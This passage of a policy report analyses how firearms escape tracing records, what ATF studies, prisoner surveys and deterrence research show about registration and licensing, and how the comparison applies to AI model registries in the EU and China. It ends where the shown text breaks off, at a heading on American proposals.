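The simplest route is a private sale. Under federal law, an owner who occasionally sells a gun to someone in the same state doesn't have to record the sale as a dealer would. A later trace leads to the seller because the record no longer names the current holder, so the fourth link of the attribution chain fails. The seller can repair the link only if he remembers who bought the gun and is willing to say.

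An unlicensed dealer sells guns as a business without the licence that federal law requires. The fourth link fails here too, but for many guns at once. ATF's *Introduction and Methodology*, which opens its study of trafficking investigations, describes a man in Oklahoma who bought about 70 guns between March 2019 and September 2021. Police recovered three of them in crimes, and traces led to him. He told agents that he was a collector and had sold about 30 guns through an online marketplace without keeping any records. ATF gave him a warning and closed the case.

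A straw purchase makes the record wrong from the first day. The buyer on the form is a real person who passed the background check, but the gun is for someone else, so the fourth link never held. The name can still lead police to a supplier. In 2017, agents in Atlanta noticed that police had recovered two pistols about a month after the same man bought them. Police found one of them at the scene of a gang shooting in Los Angeles. The man admitted buying between 50 and 75 handguns, mainly for gang members in California. Guns he supplied kept turning up at crime scenes there for years after his sentencing.

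Theft also breaks the fourth link. If a burglar takes a pistol from a house, the trace leads to the victim, and federal law doesn't require private owners to report the loss. A pistol stolen from a shop has no purchaser to trace, but dealers must report thefts, so police at least learn that the gun was stolen. Sales records could not have helped agents investigate the theft of 67 guns from a shop in Glenville, New York, in 2017. The agents identified suspects from security cameras, number-plate readers and DNA.

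Removing the serial number breaks the second link, the readable mark. The sales record may still exist, but police can't find it unless they recover enough of the number. With a privately made firearm, the second and third links both fail, because there is usually no number to recover, and even if the maker engraved one, no sales record would match it.

### How large is each route?

ATF asked its agents about 9,708 closed trafficking investigations begun between 2017 and 2021. Agents identified at least one route, or "channel", in 8,373 of them. The table combines the case counts in ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Channels and Methods Used* with the gun counts in ATF's *Type and Volume of Firearms Trafficked*. The percentages add to more than 100 because a case can involve several channels.

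| Channel | Cases | Share of cases | Guns in those cases | Share of guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed dealing | 3,404 | 40.7% | 68,388 | 54.0% |
| Straw purchase | 3,305 | 39.5% | 37,749 | 29.8% |
| Theft from licensed dealers | 1,452 | 17.3% | 20,202 | 16.0% |
| Theft from private owners | 664 | 7.9% | 9,319 | 7.4% |
| Unlicensed manufacture | 253 | 3.0% | 8,814 | 7.0% |
| Trafficking by licensed dealers | 136 | 1.6% | 7,795 | 6.2% |

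Straw purchasing and unlicensed dealing accounted for almost the same number of cases, but the unlicensed dealing cases involved far more guns. Cases involving corrupt licensed dealers were rare but averaged 57 guns, compared with 11 for straw purchasing cases.

The gun figures leave out one case, against a company that sold unmarked silencer parts, which federal law treats as firearms. That case involved 103,111 items, while all the other cases together involved 126,575. The gun counts for unlicensed manufacture cover exactly one case fewer than the category's case total, so ATF appears to have classed the case there, among other channels. Including it would raise unlicensed manufacture from 7% of the guns to about 49%.

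The study can't show how large two of the routes are. An ordinary private sale appears only when it forms part of something illegal, because the sale itself isn't trafficking. Agents reported guns with obliterated serial numbers in 119 cases, 1.5% of those in which they knew what kind of guns were involved, but ATF doesn't give the number of guns.

Everytown's *The Supply Side of Violence* argues that trafficked guns are used in shootings more than twice as often as crime guns in general, but its evidence compares investigations with individual guns. 15% of trafficking investigations involved a gun used in a shooting, compared with 6% of traced guns. An investigation involves 16 guns on average and counts if even one of them was used in a shooting, so this comparison doesn't support the conclusion, though the conclusion may be right.

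Tracing works less well on trafficked guns. According to ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Investigations Updates and New Analysis*, police recovered 96,811 guns in trafficking investigations, and ATF traced 12,313 of them to a purchaser. One case involving silencers accounted for about 68,100 of the recoveries. Without it, ATF traced about 43% of the remaining 28,700, roughly half the usual success rate. Many of the untraced items were devices and homemade guns without serial numbers. Agents identified at least one trafficker in 80% of the investigations, but at least one final user of the guns in only 46%.

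### Why ATF's cases may not be typical

ATF warns that its investigations don't necessarily reflect how criminals typically get guns. One reason is that local police have the main responsibility for thefts from private owners, so the 7.9% in the table probably understates that route. The figure fell from 11.9% in 2017 to 4.8% in 2021, but the study can't show whether thieves supplied fewer guns or agents took fewer of those cases.

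The way investigations begin may also make straw purchases look more important in ATF's cases than they are in the market. The Atlanta and Oklahoma cases both started from sales and trace records. Someone who buys eight pistols from a shop leaves paperwork that an analyst can notice, whereas a burglar who sells one stolen revolver to a friend does not. ATF is therefore more likely to discover routes that begin with a recorded sale.

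The study also covers only closed cases. By March 2023, agents had closed 92% of the trafficking cases they began in 2017, but only 54% of those from 2021. Conspiracies with many defendants probably take longest to close, so the study may be missing some of the biggest cases from the later years.

### What prisoners report

Surveys of prisoners avoid some of these problems, because researchers ask offenders directly. *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes* (Alper and Glaze, 2019) reports on a US Bureau of Justice Statistics survey of 24,848 state and federal prisoners in 2016. About 21% had a gun with them during the offence that put them in prison. Among those who said where they got it, 43% had got it on the street or the underground market, 25% from a relative or friend or as a gift, and 10% from a shop, pawnbroker, flea market or gun show, while 6% had stolen it.

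Only 6.9% of these prisoners had bought their gun from a licensed dealer in their own name, so if police had recovered every gun and traced it to its last sale by a dealer, they would have identified the offender in only about 7% of cases. The purchaser still had the gun in a larger share of successful traces, about 13%, but many of those guns come from cases less serious than the ones that lead to prison.

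The share also varies by crime. The survey's figures imply that about 14% of armed prisoners serving time for homicide got their gun from a retail source, compared with about 4% of those serving time for robbery. A dealer's record is therefore more likely to identify the offender in a homicide than in a robbery, perhaps because killers were less likely to have a criminal record that barred them from buying a gun.

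A smaller study in Chicago found even fewer retail purchases. In autumn 2013, Cook and other researchers interviewed 99 inmates of the Cook County Jail. According to Cook, only 3% of their guns came from gun stores, compared with 60% of those owned by the American public. Dealers' records therefore can't have named much more than 3% of the inmates. About three-quarters of the guns that inmates had access to before their arrest came through people they knew. The sheriff had selected the inmates for their deep involvement with guns and gangs, so the figures don't apply to offenders in general.

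A later survey of 221 prisoners from Chicago found a similar pattern. *Key Findings* (Cook, Pollack and White, 2019) reports that 48% of the guns were bought or traded for, 14% were gifts and 6% were stolen. Friends supplied 30% of the guns.

The surveys and ATF's investigations describe different points in a gun's history. Prisoners describe the last transfer, whereas ATF often investigates an earlier one. This could explain why theft accounts for 6% of prisoners' guns but features in 22% of ATF's investigations. A prisoner who bought a pistol on the street may not know whether the seller got it from a burglar or a straw purchaser. The surveys are therefore weak evidence of how guns first leave dealers' records, although they are good evidence that offenders rarely appear in those records.

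### Guns with no record to begin with

In 2000 ATF said that virtually every crime gun in the United States started out as a legal firearm. It now says this is no longer true, because police in many places recover large numbers of privately made guns. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms Updates and New Analysis* reports that police submitted 1,629 suspected privately made guns for tracing in 2017, 19,273 in 2021 and 27,490 in 2023. Their share of all US trace requests rose from about 0.5% to about 5% between 2017 and 2023. Police submit these guns mainly so that ATF can count them, since most have no markings that could lead to a purchaser.

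Part of the rise comes from police learning to recognise and report such guns, though ATF thinks they still recover many more than they submit. California's share of the total fell from 55% in 2017–2021 to 39% in 2022–2023 as reports from other states increased.

The rapid growth may have ended in 2022. The total barely changed between 2022 and 2023, but it includes conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire like a machine gun. ATF counted 2,924 of these devices in 2022 and 5,816 in 2023. Without them, the total fell by about 11%, from 24,308 to 21,674. This evidence of a decline is tentative because another ATF table lists fewer devices for the same two years.

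Many of these guns started as commercial kits. Of the trafficking investigations where agents knew how the makers had got their components, 82% involved commercial kits or parts. Manufacturers must put a serial number on a gun's frame or receiver, its main structural part, but kit sellers argued that an unfinished part was not yet a frame or receiver.

In 2022 the Biden administration issued a rule to close this gap. WBHM's *Ghost guns may make a comeback, despite a Supreme Court ruling* explains that the rule treated certain kits like complete firearms, so companies had to sell them with serial numbers and background checks. Licensed dealers also had to mark and record any privately made guns they acquired. The rule took effect in August 2022, so it may have contributed to the levelling-off, but at least 17 states also have their own laws on privately made guns.

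Opponents sued, and a federal court in Texas threw out the whole rule. An appeals court agreed that ATF had exceeded its authority in regulating kits and unfinished parts. The Supreme Court disagreed, by seven votes to two, in Bondi v. VanDerStok in March 2025. The Gun Control Act allows ATF to regulate kits and unfinished frames or receivers that someone can readily convert into working ones, according to a summary of the decision by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation. The Court did not decide whether the rule was constitutional, and its decision still allows disputes over particular kits.

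The rule's future is uncertain. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of Biden-era gun regulations, and in April 2026 the Justice Department told the rule's opponents that a new version was coming, according to AmmoLand's *DOJ Reverse Course Again on Frames & Receivers Rule, New Rewrite Coming* (2026). In August a federal judge, Reed O'Connor, ruled that the provisions on kits violate the Second Amendment and are unconstitutionally vague, as the Washington Examiner's *Federal court strikes down Biden-era ATF ghost gun restrictions* reports. His order protects one company, Defense Distributed, and all current and future members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group (TechSpot, 2026). ATF's restrictions could therefore apply to fewer people as the group gains members.

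Even if the rule survives, it can make a gun built from a kit only as traceable as one from a shop. Its first buyer can still sell it privately or lose it to a thief. The rule also can't ensure that a gun made at home with a 3D printer and no kit has a serial number. Printers appeared in only about 7% of the investigations where agents knew the makers' equipment, but ATF says police are finding more printed guns.

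### Sending private sales through dealers

The main remedy for gaps in the records is to require private sellers to sell through a licensed dealer, who checks the buyer and records the transfer. California requires this for almost all transfers. If the collector in Oklahoma had sold his 30 guns this way, a dealer would have recorded every buyer.

However, police would also need to find that record. A federal trace usually ends with the first retail purchaser, who would have to tell police which dealer handled the resale. In a state with a central file of transfers, police can look up the latest buyer directly. The remedy therefore works best with a registry, but many of the remedy's supporters do not propose one.

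Requiring private sales to go through dealers does little about the other ways guns move beyond the records. A straw purchaser already buys from a dealer, a thief won't go to a dealer to register a stolen pistol, and a gun without a serial number remains untraceable unless its owner brings it in for marking.

Compliance is hard to measure because a sale that bypasses the dealer leaves no record. Some sellers in California apparently ignore the rule, since ATF's Los Angeles division closed 112 investigations into unlicensed dealing during the study period. But that number doesn't measure what share of private sales bypass dealers.

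We can learn little from this evidence about ordinary owners, most of whom may comply. But the sellers who matter most for tracing crime guns are the least likely to comply. Someone selling a pistol to a friend with a felony conviction knows that the friend would fail the background check. Many of the prisoners who bought guns on the street bought them from people already breaking the law, and another legal requirement would not have put those sales on record.

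State borders weaken the remedy further, because a state can require its own residents to use a dealer but can't require this of sellers in neighbouring states. Between 2019 and 2023, police in California recovered and traced 37,182 guns that came from Arizona or Nevada. About two-thirds of the traced guns from Chicago gang members came from outside Illinois, including 24% from Indiana.

A rule on private sales can make guns harder to get even if it produces no useful records. Cook found that underground sellers in Chicago were well aware of the legal risks and mostly dealt with people they knew. A buyer who lacks such connections may struggle to find a gun, though this may not reduce crime. The rule also gives detectives a reason to question the last recorded owner, who should be able to point to a dealer's record if he sold the gun. At present he can say that someone stole it, but a duty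 to report thefts promptly would make that excuse harder to use, because an honest owner would normally have reported the theft before police recovered the gun.

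## Have registration and tracing reduced gun crime?

Offenders seldom appear in sales records, but their suppliers often do, so keeping records could reduce gun crime if it made suppliers afraid of being caught.

### Whom could a record deter?

Registration and tracing records seldom name the shooter, so he usually has the least to fear from them. Some shooters buy guns in their own name and don't mind the record, because they expect to die in the attack or be caught anyway.

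A straw purchaser is more exposed, since his name is on the form and his risk of discovery grows with every gun he passes on. Suppose that police recover and trace 5% of the guns such buyers supply, each independently of the others. Someone who buys a single pistol for a cousin then has a 5% chance of being named in a trace. The chance of being named at least once rises to 40% with ten guns and 92% with fifty. The record is therefore a serious threat mainly to people who buy in bulk.

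However, people who are named may still go unpunished. As Giffords' *State Laws to Reduce Gun Trafficking* (2016) points out, a straw purchaser can falsely claim a loss or theft with impunity where owners don't have to report one. The collector in Oklahoma got only a warning, without having to claim a loss or theft.

*Intervening in Gun Markets* (Ridgeway, Braga and colleagues, 2011) tested whether reminding buyers about the record changes what they do. Before collecting their guns, randomly chosen buyers in two Los Angeles neighbourhoods got a letter warning that police could trace the gun to them and that they had to record any transfer. These buyers later reported thefts at a rate of 18 per 1,000 guns per year, compared with 7 for buyers who didn't get the letter.

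A letter can't cause burglaries, so either it made honest owners more likely to report real thefts, or it prompted straw purchasers to prepare an alibi. In both cases buyers took the record seriously, but in the second, some of them would also have learned to evade it.

A licensed dealer is the easiest person in the supply chain to find. He has a shop and a licence he could lose, and the trace of every new gun he sells includes him, whoever bought it. A trafficker who pays other people to buy guns for him doesn't appear in the records, so his main worry is that one of them will inform on him.

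### Certainty and severity

Criminologists distinguish the certainty of being caught from the severity of the punishment. The review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (Nagin, 2013) finds much more consistent evidence of deterrence from certainty, specifically the chance of arrest, than from severity. Lengthening prison sentences that are already long adds little deterrence.

Harsher sentences do deter some crime. Under California's "three strikes" law, offenders with two serious convictions faced 25 years to life for a third felony. *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2007) compared these offenders with similar ones who had been tried for two serious crimes but convicted of only one. The threat of the longer sentence reduced felony arrests by 17–20%, a modest effect for sentences that long.

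The best evidence that a registry can deter crime comes from DNA databases. In 2005 Denmark greatly expanded the group of suspects whose DNA profiles police could store. *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* (Anker, Doleac and Landersø, 2021) found that adding people to the database reduced their reoffending over the next year by up to 42%. It also estimated that a 1% increase in the chance of detection reduced crime by more than 2%.

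A DNA profile is far more useful for identifying an offender than a gun registration, though. It identifies someone who was at the scene, and he can't sell it or claim it was stolen. The Danish result suggests that records deter people strongly when they lead straight to the offender, which gun records seldom do.

In 2022 Congress made punishment for suppliers more severe by creating a specific federal offence of straw purchasing, with a maximum sentence of 15 years, or 25 if the buyer knew that the gun was for certain serious crimes. But punishment is far from certain. The Government Accountability Office (2018), in *Few Individuals Denied Firearms Purchases Are Prosecuted*, examined people who failed the federal background check, many of whom had given false answers on a form bearing their name and address. Of about 112,000 denials in fiscal year 2017, ATF referred about 12,700 to its field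 offices for investigation, and federal prosecutors had charged 12 people by June 2018.

Many of the people denied had probably made honest mistakes, and the check had already stopped the sale. Still, the authorities knew who they were and prosecuted only about one in 9,000. A registry does little to make punishment more certain if authorities rarely act on the names in it.

### What RAND's reviews have found

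*The Science of Gun Policy*, by the research organisation RAND, is the fullest assessment of American gun laws and grades the evidence on each type of law. The fifth and last scheduled edition (RAND, 2026), published in January, covers 18 types of policy and 207 studies, up from 67 studies in the first edition.

RAND groups laws on sales reporting, recording and registration together. The second edition of its gun policy review, which *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) accompanied, found only inconclusive evidence about their effects. That rating appears not to have improved since. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) covers the laws for which the fifth edition found at least some evidence of an effect, and registration is not among them.

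"Inconclusive" means that the studies' results conflict, or that the only study found an effect too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The next grade, "limited", requires at least one adequate study with a statistically significant effect and no equally good study with conflicting results. "Moderate" requires at least two such studies. "Supportive", the highest grade, requires at least three with effects in the same direction, drawn from at least two independent datasets.

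A law graded inconclusive may still reduce gun crime. Rosanna Smart, who oversees the reviews, told The Trace (2024) that weak evidence doesn't mean a law is ineffective or not worth trying. For example, if a registry prevented 5% of gun homicides in a state with 200 a year, it would save ten lives a year, but chance alone would typically move the annual total by about 14. Researchers can reduce this noise by averaging over many years and states, but over a longer period, other laws, policing and the drug trade also change.

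The available data are also poor. Since 2003, Congress has attached conditions to ATF's budget, known as the Tiahrt amendments. RAND's *Improving Gun Policy Science* says they block most researchers from studying detailed trace data, so most researchers can't use the best evidence on tracing to test whether it works. The totals ATF publishes can't answer many of the questions about how guns pass from legal buyers to criminals.

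The evidence for licensing is slightly stronger. In its new edition, RAND says it is more confident that permit-to-purchase laws, which require a buyer to get a permit first, may reduce homicides. Napoletano reports a grade of "limited" for the evidence on both gun homicides and homicides overall. RAND had already found limited evidence that licensing reduces mass shootings in the 2024 edition. This puts licensing only one grade above registration, and well below laws on storing guns safely away from children, which have the highest grade.

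### The permit laws of Connecticut and Missouri

Much of the evidence for licensing comes from two states that changed their laws in opposite directions. Connecticut began requiring a permit for handgun purchases in October 1995. Applicants needed a background check and at least eight hours of safety training, and the minimum age rose from 18 to 21. Missouri had for decades required handgun buyers to get a permit from the local sheriff, but it repealed that law in August 2007.

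*Association Between Connecticut's Permit-to-Purchase Handgun Law and Homicides* (Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues, 2015) estimated what would have happened in Connecticut without the law. It used a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of other states chosen so that its past homicide rates resembled Connecticut's. It found that gun homicides over the law's first ten years were 40% lower in Connecticut than in the mixture. Homicides without guns showed no similar fall, which is some reassurance that the study hadn't just picked up a general decline in violence.

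*Effects of the Repeal of Missouri's Handgun Purchaser Licensing Law on Homicides* (Webster, Crifasi and Vernick, 2014) found that the state's gun homicide rate rose by roughly a quarter after the repeal, relative to the rate expected from other states and national trends. The rate of killings without guns did not rise similarly. Dealers inside Missouri had sold a little over half of the state's traced crime guns before the repeal, and about 70% a few years later. Criminals seem to have found it easier to get guns locally once buyers no longer had to visit the sheriff.

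*Purchaser Licensing, Point-of-Sale Background Check Laws, and Firearm Homicide and Suicide in 4 US States* (McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues, 2020) re-examines both states with data up to 2017. It estimates that gun homicides were 28% lower in Connecticut because of its law and 47% higher in Missouri because of the repeal.

Critics object that the results depend heavily on the comparison. Rhode Island made up most of the synthetic Connecticut, so an unusual run of killings in one small state could produce much of the estimated effect. The results also depend on the years studied, since the estimated reduction in Connecticut shrank from 40% to 28% when the researchers followed the state for longer. A 28% reduction would still be very large for a single gun law.

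Other changes in Missouri make the effect of dropping permits harder to isolate. The state widened its self-defence law in the same year, and RAND links laws that make it easier to use deadly force in public to more homicides. Violence also followed the police shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson in 2014. That violence can't explain the first study's result, because its data ended before then, but it may help explain why the later estimate is almost twice as large.

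Much of this research comes from one group at Johns Hopkins University, whose Center for Gun Violence Solutions promotes gun laws as well as studying them. Webster, the center's best-known researcher, has testified against a gun dealer in court. This doesn't make the results wrong, but replication by other teams would be stronger evidence than another paper from the same one. Researchers also have few law changes left to study. *Association of firearm purchaser licensing laws with intimate partner homicide* (Oliphant, Crifasi and colleagues, 2025) adds Maryland's adoption of licensing and Michigan's partial repeal, but that still makes only four states.

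### Permits, checks and records come together

Even if Connecticut's permit law saved lives, it is hard to tell which part of it was responsible. Applicants had to deal with the police in person, wait, take a class and be at least 21, and they needed the permit for private purchases too. Any of these requirements could have deterred a straw purchaser, as could knowing that the authorities had his name.

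Background checks alone probably weren't responsible. Tufts University School of Medicine reports that gun homicide rates are on average 18% lower in states that require permits than in states with universal background checks alone, though other differences between the states could explain that gap. *Effects of comprehensive background-check policies on firearm fatalities in 4 states* also notes that earlier studies of extending checks to private sales found no effect in multiple states. Those laws dated from the 1990s, when criminal records were much less complete, so newer laws could work better.

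The effect of registration is even harder to isolate, since several states' registries grew out of their permit schemes. More sophisticated statistics can't easily solve this, as Murphy and Morral (2026) explain in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies*. States often pass related laws close together, which leaves few years in which one law applies without the other. With only 50 states, the estimates become so uncertain that a study can miss a real effect, exaggerate it, or get its direction wrong. Studies can avoid some of these problems by counting how many gun laws each state has, but this treats a registry as interchangeable with a waiting period.

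*Relationship Between Licensing, Registration, and Other Gun Sales Laws and the Source State of Crime Guns* (Webster, Vernick and Hepburn, 2001) came closest to comparing the two policies directly. It used traces from 25 cities to see how many crime guns came from dealers in the same state.

| Laws in the city's state | Number of cities | Average share of crime guns first sold in that state |
|---|---|---|
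| Both licensing and registration | 5 | 33.7% |
| One of the two | 7 | 72.7% |
| Neither | 13 | 84.2% |

The pattern suggests that licensing and registration together discourage local dealers and buyers from supplying criminals, while either policy alone does much less. But five cities is a small sample, and they may differ from the others in ways the study didn't adjust for. The shares also don't measure crime. If criminals in those five cities replaced local guns with the same number from other states, the policies wouldn't have made anyone safer.

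### Canada's long-gun registry

Canada is a better test in one respect, because it registered ordinary rifles and shotguns nationally and then stopped. It had registered handguns since 1934. After a gunman murdered 14 women at the École Polytechnique in Montreal in 1989, campaigners pressed for stricter laws, and in 1995 Parliament passed the Firearms Act. Gun owners had to have a licence by 2001 and to register their rifles and shotguns by 2003. Supporters hoped that registration would make owners store and sell guns more carefully, and help police trace guns and know what weapons to expect at an address.

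The programme's cost became a scandal. The government had originally told Parliament that fees would cover all but about C$2 million of it. In 2002 the Auditor General reported that the programme would cost more than C$1 billion by 2004–05 and collect about C$140 million in fees. These figures cover licensing as well as registration, and building the system cost much more than running it. By 2010 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) estimated that dropping long-gun registration would save no more than about C$4 million a year.

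By 2010, police were querying the registry well over 10,000 times a day, but many of these queries were automatic, because the main police database also searched the gun records whenever an officer looked up a name or address. The total is therefore weak evidence of how often officers learned something useful.

Registration has helped in some investigations. In 2005 James Roszko killed four RCMP officers near Mayerthorpe, Alberta, and then himself. One of his guns was a rifle registered to Shawn Hennessey's grandfather. The grandfather was innocent, but the record helped police find Hennessey and his brother-in-law, and the rifle helped show that they had armed Roszko and driven him to the scene. Both pleaded guilty to manslaughter.

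Findings differ on whether Canada's 1995 gun law reduced homicide. In a French-language study, Blais, Gagné and Linteau (2011) compared provinces from 1974 to 2004 and linked the law to a fall in gun homicides of 5–10%, depending on the province. Langmann (2012), in *Canadian Firearms Legislation and Effects on Homicide 1974 to 2008*, tried several statistical methods and found no significant benefit. He reached the same conclusion in a later paper with data up to 2016.

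Canadian homicide rates had been falling since the 1970s, so estimates of the act's effect depend on how a researcher assumes the trend would have continued without it. Canada also phased in owner licensing and registration within a few years of each other, so even the favourable result reflects the whole act rather than registration alone.

Canada's Conservative government repealed long-gun registration in April 2012 and had the data destroyed. It kept owner licensing and the handgun registry, which should have made it possible to separate the effect of long-gun registration from that of licensing. In 2013, the first full year without the long-gun registry, Canada's gun homicide rate was the lowest since comparable records began in 1974. It then rose steeply, and police recorded about twice as many gun homicides in 2017 as in 2013. But handguns and gang killings accounted for most of the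 increase, and handguns still had to be registered, so the increase is hard to attribute to the repeal.

A large protective effect from registering long guns should probably have shown up in these years, but a small one could easily have gone undetected. Any deterrent effect may also take years to wear off, because owners who had once registered their guns might go on behaving as if police could find them.

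Canada has since moved towards the American model. In 2022, it began requiring gun businesses outside Quebec to keep sales records for at least 20 years, which gives police a way to trace long guns without a central list of owners. Quebec, however, opened its own long-gun registry in 2018 after losing a court battle to keep its part of the data.

### New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand abandoned its registry of long guns in 1983, partly because so many entries were out of date, and relied on licensing owners instead. After a gunman killed 51 people at two Christchurch mosques in 2019, Parliament voted to bring registration back. The new registry opened in June 2023. Owners have until August 2028 to enter all their guns, though many have to do so sooner, for example when they buy or sell a gun or renew a licence.

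For most of that period the registry will be incomplete, and the missing guns won't be a random sample, because careful owners tend to register early. Whether or not crime falls early on, the result would be weak evidence of whether the registry works. The old registry's fate suggests that a more useful test is whether the entries are still accurate in ten years.

After the Port Arthur massacre of 1996, in which 35 people died, Australia's states agreed to register all firearms, license owners, ban many rapid-firing long guns and buy back those already in circulation. *Association Between Gun Law Reforms and Intentional Firearm Deaths in Australia* (Chapman, Alpers and Jones, 2016) found that gun deaths fell faster after the reforms. But deaths by other methods also fell faster, so the study could not determine how much of the change was due to the gun laws. Registration was also only one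 of several reforms, so Australia is poor evidence for the effect of registration in particular.

The states' separate registers don't share information well. In December 2022, attackers in Wieambilla, Queensland, killed two police officers and a neighbour. A year later Australia's governments agreed to build a national register linking the state systems. The federal government is contributing A$161 million, and the target date is mid-2028.

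Australian governments promised to speed up the national firearms register after two gunmen attacked a Jewish celebration at Bondi Beach in December 2025 and killed 15 people. Police said that one of the attackers was a licensed owner with six registered guns, so registration did not deter him. A better-connected system might help officials notice that a licence holder has become dangerous, but they would still have to review the licence and act.

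### Maryland's cartridge cases

Maryland tried to create a record that police could use without recovering the gun. A pistol leaves tiny marks on the metal cartridge cases it ejects. From 2000, manufacturers had to supply a test-fired case with every new handgun sold in the state, and the police scanned the marks into a database. If a shooter left a case behind, police would search the database by computer for similar marks and, if they found a match, use the sales record to identify the buyer.

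Maryland collected more than 300,000 cartridge cases and spent about US$5 million. When the state ended the scheme in 2015, The Baltimore Sun reported that investigators had never solved a crime with the collection. They had used it in 26 investigations, but each time they already knew which gun they were looking for.

Part of the failure was technical. The computer only ranks the most similar cartridge cases, which an examiner then compares under a microscope. As the collection grows, the true match gets harder to find, because more guns of the same make leave nearly identical marks and push it down the list. *Ballistic Imaging* (National Research Council, 2008) advised against a national database of this kind for that reason.

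The database also shared a weakness with ordinary traces. It covered only new handguns sold in Maryland, and even a perfect match would have identified only the first buyer. Police get much more from a separate federal network that records cartridge cases from crime scenes and from test-fires of recovered guns. It can link one shooting to another even if nobody knows who owns the gun. The network is useful because nearly everything in it already has some connection to a crime.

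### Pressure on dealers

The most encouraging results come from using traces against suppliers. ATF's *Commerce in Firearms in the United States* (2000) found that about 1% of retail dealers and pawnbrokers had sold 57% of the guns traced to active dealers in 1998. Some of them were simply large shops, but police can still concentrate on a manageable number of businesses.

In 1999 a gun shop near Milwaukee received bad publicity because more crime guns had been traced to it than to any other dealer in the country. It stopped selling "Saturday night specials", which are small, cheap handguns. Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli (2006), in *Effects of a Gun Dealer's Change in Sales Practices on the Supply of Guns to Criminals*, counted guns that police recovered within a year of sale. The number from that shop fell by 76%, and the number in the whole city fell by 44%. If criminals had just switched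 to other local dealers, the city's total would have stayed roughly the same.

The effect may have depended on publicity. A follow-up study, *Temporal Association Between Federal Gun Laws and the Diversion of Guns to Criminals in Milwaukee* (Webster et al., 2012), found that the flow of new crime guns from the same shop roughly tripled after the 2003 Tiahrt amendment restricted the release of trace data. The study covers only one shop, and its management or customers may have changed for other reasons. But the result fits the idea that dealers behave better when outsiders can see how many of their guns turn up in crimes.

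In the late 1990s, police in Chicago and Detroit also tested gun dealers by sending undercover officers to pose as obvious straw purchasers, and the authorities sued dealers who sold to them. *Effects of Undercover Police Stings of Gun Dealers on the Supply of New Guns to Criminals* (Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues, 2006) found that the supply of new guns to criminals fell abruptly by about 46% in Chicago and fell gradually in Detroit. It didn't change significantly in Gary, Indiana, where the city also sued dealers.

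New York City used traces to choose which gun dealers to sue. In 2006 it sued 27 dealers in other states whose guns kept turning up in the city, after private investigators had staged straw purchases in their shops. Most agreed to let a court-appointed monitor supervise their sales. *Spurring Responsible Firearms Sales Practices Through Litigation* (Webster and Vernick, 2013) studied ten of these dealers and found that the chance of police recovering one of their guns in a New York crime fell by 84%.

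These effects are much larger than anyone has shown for a registry of owners, and they fit what criminologists know about how the certainty of being caught deters crime. A dealer who thinks a buyer might be an undercover officer has to consider that any suspicious sale could get him caught. He could also lose his business, so the penalty doesn't have to be prison. Colorado now applies commercial pressure as well. Giffords (2025) reports that a new law requires the state to review dealers' trace data, inspection results and thefts before awarding them contracts.

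However, all these studies measured the supply of new guns, and none showed that fewer people were shot. Gang members in Chicago typically had guns more than a decade old, and a criminal who can't get a new pistol may use an old one instead. The older gun may cost more or take longer to find, which could prevent some shootings, but nobody has measured how many.

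## What would an AI registry record?

Firearm tracing has had its largest effect on the behaviour of gun dealers, who are few and easy to find. Most AI registries would also list businesses. An entry typically names the company that developed a model or supplies an agent, but not the people who use it. A few schemes, mainly for agents and rented computing power, come closer to identifying the user.

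### Models in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains two main registration duties. One applies to general-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of task, if they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. The Commission must publish a list of these models and can add to it on its own initiative, but it has to protect trade secrets in the notifications.

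A common way to estimate the operations used in training is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the fragments of words in the training data) and then by six. The largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The developer of a new model this size would therefore have to notify the Commission. The entry would name the developer, but not the people who might download the weights. A fixed threshold also becomes less useful over time, as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation.

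A developer that ignores the duty can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission impose these fines from August 2026.

The Act also covers high-risk systems, which are products for sensitive purposes such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Before selling one, the provider must register itself and the product in an EU database, giving its contact details and the product's intended purpose. Public authorities that use such systems must register too. Anyone can search most of the database, but entries on policing, migration and border control are in a restricted section. The maximum fine is the same as for large models.

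This duty was originally due to start in August 2026. The European Commission's *tehisintellekti käsitlev digivaldkonna koondpakett* (2025), a package of amendments known in English as the digital omnibus on AI, proposed postponing the rules for such products until December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed that providers no longer have to register products they consider exempt from the high-risk rules.

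The database could help a rejected job applicant find out who made the software used to reject her. It would do little to help a scam victim, because a fraudster can write convincing messages with an ordinary chatbot that isn't in the database.

### Models in China

China registers AI services. Since 2022, companies have had to file details of certain recommendation algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and rules that took effect in August 2023 extended this duty to generative AI. The duty applies to services offered to the public that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most chatbots. A company that builds an AI tool only for its own staff doesn't have to file.

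Besides filing, providers of generative AI must carry out a security assessment, which includes testing how the model answers politically sensitive questions. In practice they need the regulator's acceptance before launching, so the system is closer to licensing than to a simple register. The regulator publishes the names of accepted services, which numbered 302 by the end of 2024. A company whose app runs on another company's accepted model can use a simpler local registration.

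Under the algorithm rules, a company that refuses to correct a violation can be fined at most 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000). But the authorities can also order a company to suspend its service, which is probably a much greater threat.

Apps have to display the name and filing number of the model they use. Investigators can use these to trace an app to a company, but not to identify the customer who misused it. A separate rule, in force since January 2023, requires providers of AI that generates text, images or video to verify their users' real identities, for example through a phone number. If Chinese police know which account produced a fraudulent video, they can ask the company whose account it is without consulting the filing register.

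### American proposals for models

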